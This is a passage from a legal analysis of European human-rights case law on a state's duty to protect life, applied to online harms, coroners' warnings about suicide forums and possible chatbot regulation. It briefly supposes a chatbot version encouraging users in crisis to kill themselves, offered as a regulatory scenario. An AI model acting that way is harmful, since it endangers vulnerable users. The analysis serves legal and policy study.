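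The Court relied instead on a 24-page list of publications that the applicants had submitted. It included hundreds of articles from 1930 onwards, many of them in well-known British medical journals. Malta modelled its medical degree on the British one, and many of its graduates continued their training in Britain. Maltese law also made the Superintendent of Public Health responsible for following medical developments and advising the government. The judges found it "inconceivable" that at least the country's most senior medical officials had no access to this research. They also noted that a Maltese court had held the yard responsible for another worker's death from asbestosis in 1979. They concluded that Malta knew or ought to have known of the danger from the early 1970s at the latest.

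The family showed that the research was available and that the state employed somebody whose job was to follow it. They did not have to prove that any official had read it. The burden then moved to the government, which did not produce even a signed statement from a doctor that Maltese physicians had been unaware of the findings. A state with a better defence might have persuaded the Court to accept a later date. Asbestos was also an unusually clear case, with several decades of research behind it by 1970. The judgment gives less guidance on a danger for which the first studies are only a year or two old and disagree.

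Malta's later laws were not enough to meet its duties. The 1987 regulations did not mention asbestos, and there was no evidence that anyone enforced even their general provisions on toxic materials. Malta adopted specific rules on asbestos in 2003 and 2006, when the workers had left the yard or were about to leave. The Court found a breach of Article 2 in Attard's case and a breach of Article 8 for the surviving workers, because their illnesses were not life-threatening.

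### A school in County Cork

In Brincat, the judges cited *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), which the Grand Chamber had decided six months earlier. That case concerned inhuman treatment under Article 3, but the knowledge criterion is the same. The state paid for a primary school in Dunderrow, County Cork, which the Catholic Church owned and managed. In 1971 a parent complained about the principal to the priest who acted as the school's manager, and the priest told neither the police nor the education ministry. In 1973 the principal sexually abused a pupil, Louise O'Keeffe. A state inspector visited the school six times between 1969 and 1973 and heard of no complaint.

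No state official had any reason to suspect this man. The Grand Chamber said that it would judge Ireland by the standards of 1973 and disregard what people have since learned about abuse in schools, but it still held, by eleven votes to six, that Ireland was in breach. The state had been prosecuting sexual offences against children at a significant rate for decades. In 1931 the Carrigan Report, by a government-appointed committee, described the police commissioner's evidence that such crimes were alarmingly common and that only a small share reached a court. Ireland left the schooling of most young children to private managers, and it should have realised that they needed protection in school too.

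The majority inferred the risk in schools from figures on crime in general, which did not show that teachers were especially dangerous. It required correspondingly little of Ireland. The ministry did not have to identify the principal as a danger, but it should have had an effective way for complaints about teachers to reach a state body. The instructions of the time instead directed parents to the school's manager, a priest. A chatbot company that receives complaints from users' families and has no duty to pass them on is in much the same position as the priest.

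### Information that private firms hold

The duty to find out is harder to meet when a company treats safety information as a trade secret. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), former divers complained that working for private companies in the North Sea between the 1960s and 1990 had damaged their health. Divers who surface too quickly can suffer decompression sickness, so each company had tables that set the speed of ascent. Some companies kept their tables confidential for commercial reasons, and the Norwegian authorities authorised the dives without making the companies disclose the tables.

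The Court found a breach of Article 8 because Norway had not ensured that the divers received the information they needed to assess the risks to their health. Scientists at the time disagreed about the long-term effects of decompression, and the judges thought this uncertainty called for greater caution. The duties under Articles 2 and 8 largely overlap for dangerous activities, so the same reasoning probably applies to deaths.

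Norway had a role in approving each operation, so it was natural to expect the authorities to ask for the tables. A government that does not license a product has no similar occasion to ask for information about it. But it could hardly use the lack of licensing as an excuse if it had other evidence that the product was endangering lives, since the Court treats the absence of suitable rules as a failing in itself.

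### How much choice the state keeps

Even when the danger is clear, the Court gives governments considerable freedom in how they respond. This freedom, called the margin of appreciation, is widest on difficult social and technical questions. A state that has failed to take one measure provided for in its own law may still fulfil its duty by other means. The rule from *Osman* against disproportionate burdens also applies.

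The Court refined these principles in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). In July 2000 mudslides hit Tyrnauz, a town in the Caucasus, and killed at least eight people. A state institute that monitored mountain hazards had been warning officials since 1999 that a dam meant to hold back the mud was damaged, and had asked for observation posts to alert the population. The authorities neither repaired the dam nor set up the posts. The Court found a breach, but said that a state should have more latitude over natural events, which nobody controls, than over dangerous activities that people choose to carry out.

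According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 2, how much a state must do depends on where the threat comes from and how far the risk can be reduced. The Court also considers whether the authorities followed domestic law, whether they commissioned suitable studies before deciding, and how complex the issue was, especially if it involved conflicting rights. A government that studied a new danger seriously and chose a mild measure is therefore in a stronger position than one that did nothing.

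A chatbot is man-made and its developer can change how it responds, which points towards a narrower margin of appreciation. But rules about what it may say to a person in despair affect free expression and private life, which points towards a wider one. The margin would probably cover a choice between compulsory testing and a strict liability law, for example. It is much less likely to cover years of inaction after clear warnings, which is why Russia and Turkey lost their cases.

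### Kotilainen and the licensed gun

In all these cases the danger came from a place, a substance or an institution. Other cases concerned dangerous individuals whose victims nobody could have predicted. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the Grand Chamber accepted that a state may have a duty of diligence towards the public at large when it lets dangerous prisoners out on leave. In *Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* (2014), the Court extended this duty to a mentally disturbed man who had been under police control earlier on the day he killed his wife's lawyer. The lawyer could not have been identified beforehand as a likely victim, but the man posed a real and immediate danger. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland*, the Court did not require a real and immediate danger either.

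The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) describes how, on 7 August 2008, a detective chief inspector in the Finnish town of Kauhajoki gave a 22-year-old student permission to buy a gun. On Friday 19 September the police learned of online videos of the student firing a weapon at a shooting range, alongside pictures of him with a handgun and texts about war and dying. He belonged to an online group named after the 1999 Columbine school massacre, and had called a documentary about it "entertainment at its best". Several officers thought he was imitating the gunman in a Finnish school shooting less than a year earlier. With the chief inspector off duty, his replacement authorised them to seize the gun that afternoon, but the student had just left town for the weekend.

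On Monday the chief inspector watched the videos and interviewed the student for about fifteen minutes. The student explained that the texts were song lyrics. The chief inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. The next morning the student killed ten people at his college, and then himself.

A Finnish appeal court convicted the chief inspector of negligent breach of duty for not seizing the gun and gave him a warning. It acquitted him of negligent homicide because he had no concrete reason to expect an attack, and it refused the families compensation.

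The Strasbourg Court found nothing wrong with Finland's gun laws and accepted that the police had issued the licence lawfully. It held that the operational duty had not arisen, because the postings were cryptic and contained no threats, and the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to the students or staff. The families argued that the police should have obtained the student's medical and military records, which would have revealed severe depression and an early discharge from the army. The Court refused to blame the police for not doing so, because patients need to trust that their records are confidential. The police may look at them only when the facts justify it, which cannot be judged with hindsight.

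Finland would have won on the ordinary tests, but the majority held that guns carry such a high risk to life that the authorities owe the public a "special duty of diligence". Officials who license gun owners must step in when they learn of facts that raise concrete doubts about whether an owner still meets the conditions. The police had such facts, and they had already considered seizing the gun, a temporary precaution with a low legal threshold that would hardly have interfered with anyone's rights. *An Endeavor Towards More Situational Positive Obligations Stemming from Article 2* (Pekkarinen, 2020), an academic commentary, also locates the breach in the local police's decision not to seize the weapon. *EIT* (Asianajajaliitto, 2020), a notice from the Finnish Bar Association, reports that the vote was six to one.

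Finland was in breach because it knew of doubts about the student's fitness to own a pistol and did not take it away, although it knew of no plan to kill. The threshold was so much lower because taking the pistol away temporarily was a mild measure. The same knowledge would not have allowed the state to detain him.

Judge Eicke, who dissented, agreed with the majority on everything up to the new duty and thought the analysis should have stopped there. He accused them of devising, after the event, a rule that would have prevented it. He pointed out that Europe already regulates guns heavily and that Finland had 0.2 gun homicides per 100,000 people, against 4.46 in the United States. He also worried that officials would struggle to apply the new duty while respecting the rights of the people they were investigating.

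His objection about hindsight is not fully convincing, because several officers had wanted to seize the gun before anyone died, and one superior had agreed. The majority's treatment of causation is easier to criticize. They agreed with the Finnish court that the decision to leave the gun with the gunman could not be called causally relevant to the killings, and said that the breach was a separate matter. Yet they awarded one applicant €31,571.97 for income lost through his mother's death, finding a sufficient causal link between that loss and the breach. The two findings are consistent only if "causal" has a weaker meaning in Strasbourg than in a Finnish criminal court. That meaning is probably the usual real-prospect test, which the majority also applied.

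In its guide, the Registry groups the judgment with *Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), which concerned a killing by a man with an alleged history of violence and illegal gun ownership, in a country where many people had kept weapons after the war.

How far the duty extends beyond guns is uncertain. The majority based it on the exceptional danger of the object and the authorities' responsibility for the conditions under which people may own it. The second basis would apply to a regulator that set safety conditions for chatbots and then received credible reports that a product no longer met them. The regulator could often respond with a mild measure, such as a demand for information or a temporary restriction. Where no such regulator exists, a family would have to complain that the state never created safety conditions.

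### When faulty regulation is not enough

In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the Grand Chamber confirmed that a gap in the rules can breach the right to life only if it harmed the patient. The case concerned a man who died in 1998, some months after an operation to remove nasal polyps. He had developed meningitis, and his widow blamed a series of failures by the hospitals that treated him. A Chamber had found that Portugal failed to protect his life. The Grand Chamber reversed this and held only that Portugal's courts had dealt with her complaints too slowly and ineffectively.

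The Grand Chamber set even stricter conditions for holding a state directly responsible for a refusal of emergency care. The staff must have gone beyond ordinary negligence and denied treatment while fully aware that the patient's life was at risk. The failure must also be systemic, be linked to the harm, and result from the state's failure to regulate properly. These conditions concern hospitals, where a patient may be gravely ill whatever the staff do, and the Court has not imposed all of them in cases about dangerous activities.

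In the Ümraniye case, it was enough that the defective framework "undoubtedly played a part" in the explosion. The defect need not have been the only or main cause, but there must be a traceable connection between the missing rule and the death. A family would therefore have to identify a measure that a law on chatbots would have required, such as an effective response to users who describe a plan to die, and show that its absence made a difference in their relative's conversations. They could not win just by showing that the country had no such law.

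The other limit is that one person's negligence does not put the state in breach. Nor does a chain of unfortunate events, as the Court held in *Stoyanovi v. Bulgaria* (2010), a case about a soldier who died in a parachute exercise. *Kotilainen* shows how narrow this limit can be, since a single chief inspector made the decision that put Finland in breach. The majority said that his decision went beyond an error of judgement but gave little explanation. The best available explanation is that he was the authority responsible for enforcing the rules, so his failure was also a failure of control by the state.

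A claim about regulation is more likely to succeed when the rules protect people who cannot easily protect themselves. In *Traskunova v. Russia* (2022), a woman with schizophrenia died while taking part in clinical trials of a new drug. The Court held that people with mental disabilities need particularly strong safeguards in such trials, and that these must account for changes in their condition. Russia had rules on informed consent, but the doctors had not followed them properly. The Court found that the state had failed to protect her life.

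## Online hazards before chatbots, 2008 to 2025

Words on a screen, unlike methane or asbestos, do harm only through what their readers think or decide. The Convention also protects the freedom to write and read them. Since 2008 the European Court of Human Rights has had to take account of both facts when applying the duty to protect to the internet, mostly in cases whose victims survived. Over much of the same period, coroners in England and Wales warned ministers about suicides linked to online material. Their warnings are the best documented example of a European government learning about a danger of this kind.

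### Exposure and abuse

In 1999 somebody placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the advertisement gave his age and description, linked to a web page with his picture and telephone number, and said he wanted an intimate relationship with a male. The boy found out when a man emailed him and offered to meet. The service provider refused to tell the police who had placed the advertisement because it considered itself bound by confidentiality. Finnish law at the time gave the courts no power to order disclosure for this kind of offence.

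The boy relied on Article 8, which protects private life, and won. Finland had made the act a crime, but the judges thought a criminal law deters few people if the police cannot find out who broke it. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, summarised the ruling in *ECHR rules on identifying serious privacy infringers* (2008) as requiring states to have a legal framework that lets them identify and prosecute offenders while respecting digital rights.

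Finland had asked the Court to judge this gap in its law by the standards of the time. The Court answered that by 1999 it was common knowledge that criminals could exploit the anonymity of the internet, and that child sexual abuse had been a well-known problem for a decade. Although no official had heard of this boy or had any particular reason to worry about the dating site, the Court concluded from this general knowledge that the government had had the opportunity to prepare. The Grand Chamber later reasoned in much the same way about the Irish school in *O'Keeffe*.

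In the European Court of Human Rights case *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), the authorities knew who the victim was. Valeriya Volodina's former partner created fake profiles in her name, published intimate photographs of her, tracked her movements and sent her death threats through social media. The police took almost two years to open a criminal case about the fake profiles, then let the time limit for prosecution run out.

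She too relied on Article 8. Finland had lacked a legal power, but Russia had the legal tools to prosecute the man and never considered what it could do to protect her, as ECHRCaseLaw's *Cyberviolence against a woman by her partner* explains. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, adds that the Court might have accepted civil proceedings in a less serious case. In this case, the Court called Russia's response to a known risk of further violence "manifestly inadequate". It reached a similar result in *Bazhenov and Others v. Russia* (2025), in which private individuals had spread the applicants' personal data, including their sexual orientation, on social networks. Russia had not responded adequately or investigated whether the motive was homophobic.

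### Online posts and the deaths in Odesa

The internet played a part in *Vyacheslavova and Others v. Ukraine* (2025), an Article 2 case in the European Court of Human Rights. On 2 May 2014 supporters and opponents of Ukraine's Maidan revolution fought in the centre of Odesa, and six people died of gunshot wounds. Another 42 died later that day when a trade union building caught fire with opponents of the revolution inside. The violence began with an attack on football fans and others marching for Ukrainian unity. Social media posts had described their march as a Nazi march.

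The Court divided the state's duty into two stages. While tension was merely high in the city, Ukraine needed general rules and plans for public safety. On 28 April the security service learned that mass clashes were possible and told the other authorities, and in the following days the police cybercrime unit found posts about riots that might take place on 2 May. Officials also knew the time and route of the march and where its opponents were camped. The judges held that this established a real and immediate risk to life, so the authorities also had to take specific protective measures. The police instead prepared for an ordinary football match and brought in no reinforcements.

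Nobody could have named the victims in Odesa in advance, but the crowd was identifiable by time and place, and that was enough. The English judge in *Suresh* was unwilling to go that far for doctors under investigation, but the danger in Odesa was tied to a particular date. On any given day, people who use a chatbot while suicidal have nothing in common except the product. The nearest equivalent might be a credible report that a newly released version was encouraging users in crisis to kill themselves. Officials would then know what the danger was and roughly when it would arise, though still not whom it threatened.

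The Court listed the posts beside the intelligence report, as information that violence was coming. This supports a narrower reading than that of Joseph (2025), who thinks in *Fanning the flames of social unrest* that the posts' inflammatory nature helped to trigger the duty. The Court did say that disinformation might have contributed to the tragedy, but the applicants had complained about the police and fire services, so it never considered whether Ukraine should have acted against the posts themselves.

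Joseph regrets this, and asks when online disinformation can itself create a real and immediate risk, and whether rhetoric short of open incitement can do so. He argues that the framework duty should cover disinformation, though he concedes that social media posts, unlike some industrial activities, are not harmful by nature. The same is true of chatbots, since most conversations with them endanger nobody. This weakens the comparison with a chemical plant, but the framework duty can still apply because it is not confined to dangerous activities.

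### What changes under Article 8

Article 8 requires less of a claimant than Article 2. The boy in *K.U.* did not have to prove that his life was in danger, because serious harm to private life, which includes mental health, is enough. The judges then ask whether the state struck a fair balance between the victim and the people whose rights a protective rule would limit, and they leave governments less choice when the harm is grave. What the authorities knew still matters, as Volodina's case illustrates, but a claimant does not have to show that a death was foreseeable.

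The lower threshold also limits how far these judgments can help a bereaved family. They establish that a state may need laws against online harm and must enforce them, but not that officials should have foreseen a death. A person who survived a crisis that a chatbot had made worse could rely on *K.U.* fairly directly. The family of someone who died would also need evidence that the authorities knew, or should have known, that the product could endanger life. The family could plead both articles, which the Court applied side by side in the Maltese asbestos case.

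### Free expression

Any rule about what people may read or write online must also satisfy Article 10, which protects the freedom to express and receive information. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting health, and be necessary in a democratic society.

*Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015) is the leading case on how far a state may hold a company responsible for what appears on its site. In 2006 the news portal Delfi published an article about a ferry company, and readers left 185 comments. About 20 of them threatened or abused the company's main shareholder. Delfi deleted these about six weeks later, on the day his lawyers complained, but the Estonian courts ordered it to pay him the equivalent of about €320.

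Delfi relied on Article 10, so the Court examined whether Estonia had restricted expression too much, not whether it had done too little to protect people. The Grand Chamber held by fifteen votes to two that there was no violation. The comments included hate speech and direct threats, and the majority thought a large commercial publisher could be expected to remove such material without waiting for a complaint. They limited the ruling to professionally run news portals and excluded discussion forums and social media platforms that supply no content of their own.

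*Delfi* therefore permits regulation but does not require it. A chatbot company is in some ways closer to Delfi than to a forum owner, because its own system writes the replies. But much of what a chatbot might say to a suicidal person is lawful, and the Court is stricter with states when the content is lawful. In 2016 it found that Hungary had breached Article 10 by holding two website operators liable for comments that were vulgar but neither hateful nor threatening.

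The law must also be clear. In *Klimova and Others v. Russia* (2025), Russia had penalised people who ran social networking groups for not deleting other users' posts. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the law did not let them reasonably foresee what would happen if they left the posts up. Foreseeability thus protects regulated companies as well as potential victims. A government that only ordered chatbot companies to "prevent harm", and imposed heavy fines when a user died, could face the same objection. Companies might also respond by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, even when talking helps.

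States can still act. Joseph points out that the Court referred to platforms' "duties of care and due diligence" in a 2025 case that Google brought against Russia, and that governments can require platforms to take milder measures than removal, such as showing harmful material to fewer people. The Court has not decided whether a chatbot's replies count as expression, but chatbot users have a right to receive information. Banning a chatbot entirely would therefore be much harder to justify than regulating how it must respond to someone in crisis.

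### Private messages

*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) limits how a state may find out about danger. Russian law required messaging services to keep records of all communications for a year and their content for six months, and to give the security services access, including whatever they needed to decrypt messages. In 2017 the security service demanded this information from Telegram for six users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everybody. A Telegram user complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which found a breach of Article 8 because the law covered everyone's messages, lacked adequate safeguards against abuse, and required decryption that was disproportionate to its aim.

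Most chatbot conversations are not encrypted this way, because the company's computers have to read them to reply. The rulings on blanket storage and official access are therefore more relevant than the ruling on encryption. A European government that required companies to store every chatbot conversation for the police to search would probably lose in court on the same grounds.

It would be odd for the Court to hold a state responsible for lacking information that Article 8 forbids it to collect. In *Kotilainen*, the Court refused to blame the Finnish police for not obtaining the gunman's medical records, and the same reasoning should apply to private chats. But a government could not use *Podchasov* to excuse a failure to ask companies for statistics or test the product, since neither requires access to any identifiable person's messages.

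### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. At her inquest in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram, about 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Recommendation systems had shown her some of the material she saw online without her requesting it. A Pinterest executive accepted that the site had not been safe when she used it. Walker concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content".

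The following month, in a coroner's prevention report, he raised concerns about the lack of age checks and of separate platforms for adults and children, the way algorithms selected content, and parents' inability to see what their children were viewing. He sent the report to the platforms and to the government department then responsible for online safety, and suggested that ministers consider an independent regulator.

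According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, coroners in England and Wales must write a PFD report when an investigation reveals circumstances that create a risk of future deaths. They send it to any person or body they believe has the power to act. The recipient must reply in writing within 56 days, unless the coroner allows longer, but does not have to do what the coroner wants. The Chief Coroner normally publishes the report and the reply, and may publish the names of recipients who do not answer.

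These coroners' reports are unusually good evidence of what a state knew. Each has a date and a named recipient, and describes a danger in connection with a real death. If a department replies, that proves it received the report. A report could therefore establish when the authorities knew of a danger, as the experts' report did at Ümraniye. Even a report addressed only to a company is normally public, so a government that employs people to monitor online safety could hardly claim it had no access.

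The government had already introduced an online safety bill in Parliament before Walker's report, so the danger was known. The report put on record evidence that companies had held and officials had not seen, but only some five years after Molly died. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven weeks after the report. A court could treat the report as notice that software can show a vulnerable child harmful material the child never asked for, but hardly as notice of how a machine would behave in conversation.

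### Sixty-five warnings and 133 deaths

In October 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that Molly's family and friends founded in her memory, published *Missed chances, lost lives*, a review of coroners' warnings about online suicide forums and a poisonous substance that one forum promoted. The researchers searched more than 1,000 prevention reports and found 47 about deaths directly connected to the forums or the substance. Forty of these called for action on one or both, with 28 raising concerns about the substance and 30 about forums.

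The Home Office, the health department and the department responsible for online safety (a different department from 2023) received most of the attention. Between them they received these reports 43 times. The headline figure of 65 appears to count the two subjects separately, so that one report to one department about both the substance and a forum counts as two warnings. The breakdown is at least 31 warnings for the substance and at least 35 for forums, which adds up to 66. The foundation does not explain the difference.

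BBC News' *Bereaved families call for inquiry into government response to suicide websites* describes all 65 warnings to government departments as being about the forum and others like it, but nearly half concerned the substance. The warnings were also not all independent, since one coroner wrote eight of them. For a court, the total matters less than the date of the first clear warning and what the government did after it.

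The figure of 133 deaths is an estimate by Amrita Ahluwalia, a pharmacologist at Queen Mary University of London who has assisted British investigations. It covers people who may have died from taking the substance since 2019, whether or not they had used a forum. In the coroners' reports, the Molly Rose Foundation found 32 deaths linked to the substance and 27 linked to forums. Only 12 of the 32 people were known to have learned of the substance on a forum, though the police had not always examined their devices. The review's foreword goes beyond this evidence when it attributes all 133 deaths to the forum and the substance together.

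The Molly Rose Foundation's *Campaign Against Pro-Suicide Forums* later raised the number of deaths to at least 164. The regulator Ofcom cites the foundation for its figure of more than 130 deaths, so that figure is not an independent estimate.

The review cannot show how many of these people would have lived if the forum had not existed. About 70% of them had a history of mental health difficulties, and roughly half had previously harmed themselves, attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts. People with such histories are more likely to look for such a forum. The foundation cites research that found a sharp rise in posts about the substance in the second half of 2019, around the time deaths began to increase. This timing makes a link plausible but does not show how strong it is.

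Prevention reports are also an incomplete sample, because some coroners write them more readily than others and published versions can omit details that would connect a death to a forum. The true number of deaths could well be higher.

### The government's replies and the request for an inquiry

In September 2025 the Molly Rose Foundation searched the judiciary's website for replies to 60 reports sent to departments and other large public bodies, and found replies to only 39. It could not tell whether the rest were late or did not exist. Replies about the forums mostly pointed to forthcoming legislation, first the Online Harms White Paper, then the Online Safety Bill, then the Act, which Parliament passed in 2023. Many used the same template. Replies about the substance described work across government. In April 2021 the health department wrote of significant progress in making the substance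 harder to obtain, and in 2024 it listed 30 "live actions and interventions". The foundation counted 15 further prevention reports about deaths linked to the substance after April 2021.

Duties on illegal content under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) began three weeks later. The forum, based in the United States, blocked UK visitors in July 2025, but the block was unreliable, and in May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000. The forum then closed most of the remaining gaps in the block. In July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal routes left, because it could ask a court to block a site only while the provider was still breaking the rules. The provider had not paid the fine. Major search engines had removed links to the forum, and Ofcom was working with the government on whether to strengthen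 its powers.

Parliament had foreseen part of this difficulty, and the House of Lords amended the Online Safety Bill so that small but dangerous sites could face additional duties. Ofcom advised the technology secretary not to use this option, and he followed the advice despite strong opposition in both Houses.

In October 2025 the law firm Leigh Day, acting for seven bereaved families, asked the prime minister and three other ministers for a statutory public inquiry. Its letter, *Statutory Inquiry into Deaths* (2025), argues that an inquest examines a single death and cannot judge whether the regulatory framework is adequate. The government at first would not say whether it would consider an inquiry, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, later refused one. In September 2026 the families asked his successor, Andy Burnham, for one. The Molly Rose Foundation's record of the campaign, which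 runs to October 2026, mentions no inquiry. Its latest entry reports that the Home Office has proposed tighter regulation of the substance and begun a consultation.

### What the warnings would prove under Article 2

The government would find it very hard to argue that it did not know about the danger, because coroners had repeatedly warned the responsible departments since 2019 and the departments had replied.

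A family relying on the framework duty would still have to show that the government's response was inadequate, and the arguments differ for the forum and the substance. On the forum, the government could say that it was preparing a complex law that affected free expression, that the site operated from another country, and that Ofcom opened an investigation as soon as it had the power. States have a wide margin of appreciation on such questions, but nearly six years from the first warnings in 2019 to enforceable duties is a long time when the government knew that people were dying.

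The complaint about the substance is stronger, because stricter controls on selling a poison restrict nobody's speech and did not have to wait for the Online Safety Act. At the inquest into the death of Hannah Aitken, a 22-year-old who died in September 2023, the Home Office gave evidence that the Poisons Act was aimed at preventing terrorism and that no system of regulation addressed the risk of suicide from the substance. Leigh Day's *Bereaved families and survivors call for public inquiry* (2025) reports that the coroner called on government departments to take responsibility for that risk. The Home Office thus described the kind of gap that the Court criticised in Malta's rules on toxic materials. A family would also have to show that tighter controls would have had a real prospect of saving their relative, which would be easier if the relative had bought the substance from a British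 seller.

Prevention reports are weak evidence for the operational duty because they describe people who have already died. Other records might be enough in particular cases. Around half of the people in the foundation's review were in contact with health services or the police. In several cases, Border Force had told the local police that a named person had ordered the substance, and officers had made a welfare check. Imogen Nunn, who died in January 2023, had told her mental health team that she had been using a suicide forum and had bought a substance. Her inquest found that the team's failure to put safeguards in place contributed to her death.

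The date of each death would also matter. A government with one or two reports could reasonably take time to find out whether they were part of a pattern. But a coroner raised a concern about easy access to the substance in November 2020, and another was still raising it in 2024. By then, the government could not say that the pattern was unclear.

The reports are not about chatbots, although the review named AI chatbots as one of the ways vulnerable people find such forums, and asked Ofcom to use its existing powers over these. The reports would help prove the government knew that people at risk of suicide look online for help in ending their lives and sometimes get it. A claim about a chatbot would need separate evidence of what the chatbot says to people at risk.

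No court appears to have ruled on whether the UK's response to these warnings breached Article 2. In their letter, the families refer to "adequate systems to protect against known risks to life", which is close to the language of the framework duty, but they do not cite the Convention, and they ask for an inquiry rather than a judgment. Under the Human Rights Act, families normally have one year to sue a public authority, although a judge can allow more time. Those whose relatives died in 2021 or 2022 may already need an extension.

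## How the meaning of an immediate risk changed, 2021 to 2025

The first warning about a dangerous product may come years before somebody dies. This is a problem for the family, because the *Osman* test requires the risk to life to have been immediate. The European Court of Human Rights had treated the methane at Ümraniye as an immediate danger that lasted nearly two years, but it had not explained in general terms when a lasting danger counts as immediate. Between 2021 and 2025 it gave three partial answers, in cases about domestic violence, climate change and illegal waste dumping.

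### Kurt v. Austria

According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), Senay Kurt first called the Austrian police in July 2010, after her husband beat her. They barred him from the family home for two weeks, and a court later gave him a suspended sentence. On 22 May 2012 she filed for divorce and went back to the police with a counsellor. She said he had choked and raped her three days earlier, and that since March he had threatened every day to kill her, or to kill their children in front of her.

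The police acted within hours. They photographed her injuries, looked up her husband's record, found no gun registered in his name and questioned the whole family. They barred him from the family home and from her parents' flat, and took his keys. A prosecutor opened criminal proceedings but did not have him detained. On 24 May he went to the police station voluntarily to ask about seeing the children, and officers noted no sign of aggression. The next day he went to the children's school, told his son's teacher he wanted to give the boy some money, and shot the boy in the school basement. Nobody had told the teacher about the family's problems, and the barring order did not cover the school.

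The Grand Chamber used the case to restate the *Osman* test for domestic violence. It held that, to know whether a victim's life is in danger, the authorities must carry out a risk assessment that is "autonomous, proactive and comprehensive". They must not rely only on the victim's view, since a frightened person may play down the danger or withdraw a complaint. They must ask questions and collect information from other agencies. The assessment must also cover everyone at risk in the family, whose levels of danger may differ. The Court recommended but did not require standard checklists based on research, and it wanted officials to keep at least a basic record.

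This makes "ought to have known" more demanding, because an authority that never made a proper assessment can no longer rely on ignorance. Seven judges who dissented on the result agreed. In their view, authorities can justifiably claim that they did not know of a real and immediate risk only if they made a comprehensive assessment.

The Grand Chamber also relaxed the meaning of "immediate". *Osman* involved events leading to a single attack, whereas domestic violence tends to recur in cycles that become more frequent and more dangerous. The Court cited its earlier judgments in *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009) and *Talpis v. Italy* (2017). In *Opuz*, a man with six reported episodes of violence had prowled around his wife's property with knives and guns before he killed her mother. In *Talpis*, the police had dealt with a drunken husband twice on the night he attacked. In such cases a risk may be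 immediate "even if the exact time and place of an attack could not be predicted". Officials must also take account of research on how domestic violence escalates.

General knowledge can therefore help officials judge one person's risk. *Kurt* does not contradict the English ruling in *Suresh*, where the judge refused to infer from statistics about doctors that a particular doctor was in danger. Under *Kurt*, the research helps officials interpret what they have learned about a particular family, and their duty to assess the risk begins when somebody reports violence to them.

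Austria still won, by ten votes to seven (Weinberger, 2021). The majority found that the police had responded at once and had identified the main risk factors, including the escalation and the separation. The husband had aimed his threats and violence mainly at his wife. Nothing suggested a danger at the school, and the police could not have expected him to obtain a gun and kill his son there. The majority accepted that a violent man's calm manner can mislead the police, and that telling the school would have been desirable in retrospect, but Austrian law did not provide for this at the time.

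The dissenters thought Austria had failed the new test. Nobody had assessed the danger to the children separately. The police had checked the register for legally owned guns but apparently never asked the wife whether her husband had one. The police had also given too little weight to the choking. The dissenters cited a study in which 43% of women murdered in domestic assaults had been choked by their partner within the previous year.

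The dissenters have the better argument about the children. The husband had said outright that he would kill them, but the majority treated this as an indirect threat to their mother. That is hard to reconcile with the majority's own rule that an assessment must look at every potential victim. Eight judges in the majority gave the best reply in a separate opinion. They wrote that even experienced officers find it difficult to predict when, where and against whom a person will be violent, and that a general risk to children in violent families could not by itself justify cutting a parent off from a child.

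Earlier cases had limited the operational duty to measures within an authority's powers, so a state could narrow its duty by granting fewer powers. In *Kurt* the Court said it must also be satisfied that the "toolbox" national law gives officials contains measures adequate to the level of danger.

A Utrecht University case note, *Kurt t. Oostenrijk (EHRM, 62903/15)*, counts six judgments on domestic violence within a year, including *Y and Others v. Bulgaria*, and discusses five that confirmed the adapted test. The European Court of Human Rights has been less flexible outside domestic violence. In *Tagiyeva v. Azerbaijan* (2022), which its guide to Article 2 cites, an unknown person stabbed a writer to death several years after a cleric's ruling against him in Iran. The Court did not find that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk.

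### KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland

In the second case nobody had been killed. Four older women and an association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, complained under Articles 2 and 8 that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes heatwaves more frequent and more deadly.

People who are still alive can complain under Article 2 only in limited circumstances, such as when an activity dangerous by its very nature has put their lives at "real and imminent" risk. The Court uses this test to decide whether a living person can invoke the right to life at all. In *Osman*, it used the similar phrase "real and immediate" risk to decide whether officials had to step in to protect someone. Both tests concern how close a danger must be, but a definition given for one does not automatically apply to the other.

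In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights defined a real risk as "a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life" and an imminent risk as one close to the person physically and in time. It then adapted the definition to climate change, where harm builds up gradually and may be irreversible. It was enough that the threat had "an element of material and temporal proximity" to the harm complained of. Article 2 should apply when a person who qualified as a victim faced a serious risk of a significant fall in life expectancy.

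The judges accepted the scientific evidence without demanding certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, had found with medium confidence that climate change increases deaths from heat, and with high confidence that older adults are among those most at risk. Neither Switzerland nor the governments that intervened on its side had given the Court reason to doubt these findings. But the judges held that Article 2 could not apply in the abstract to protect a whole population from every possible harm.

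The four women had to show that climate change affected them personally to an exceptional degree, and the Court held that they had not met this especially high threshold. The association could still bring the case on behalf of its members, without proving that any of them would have qualified alone.

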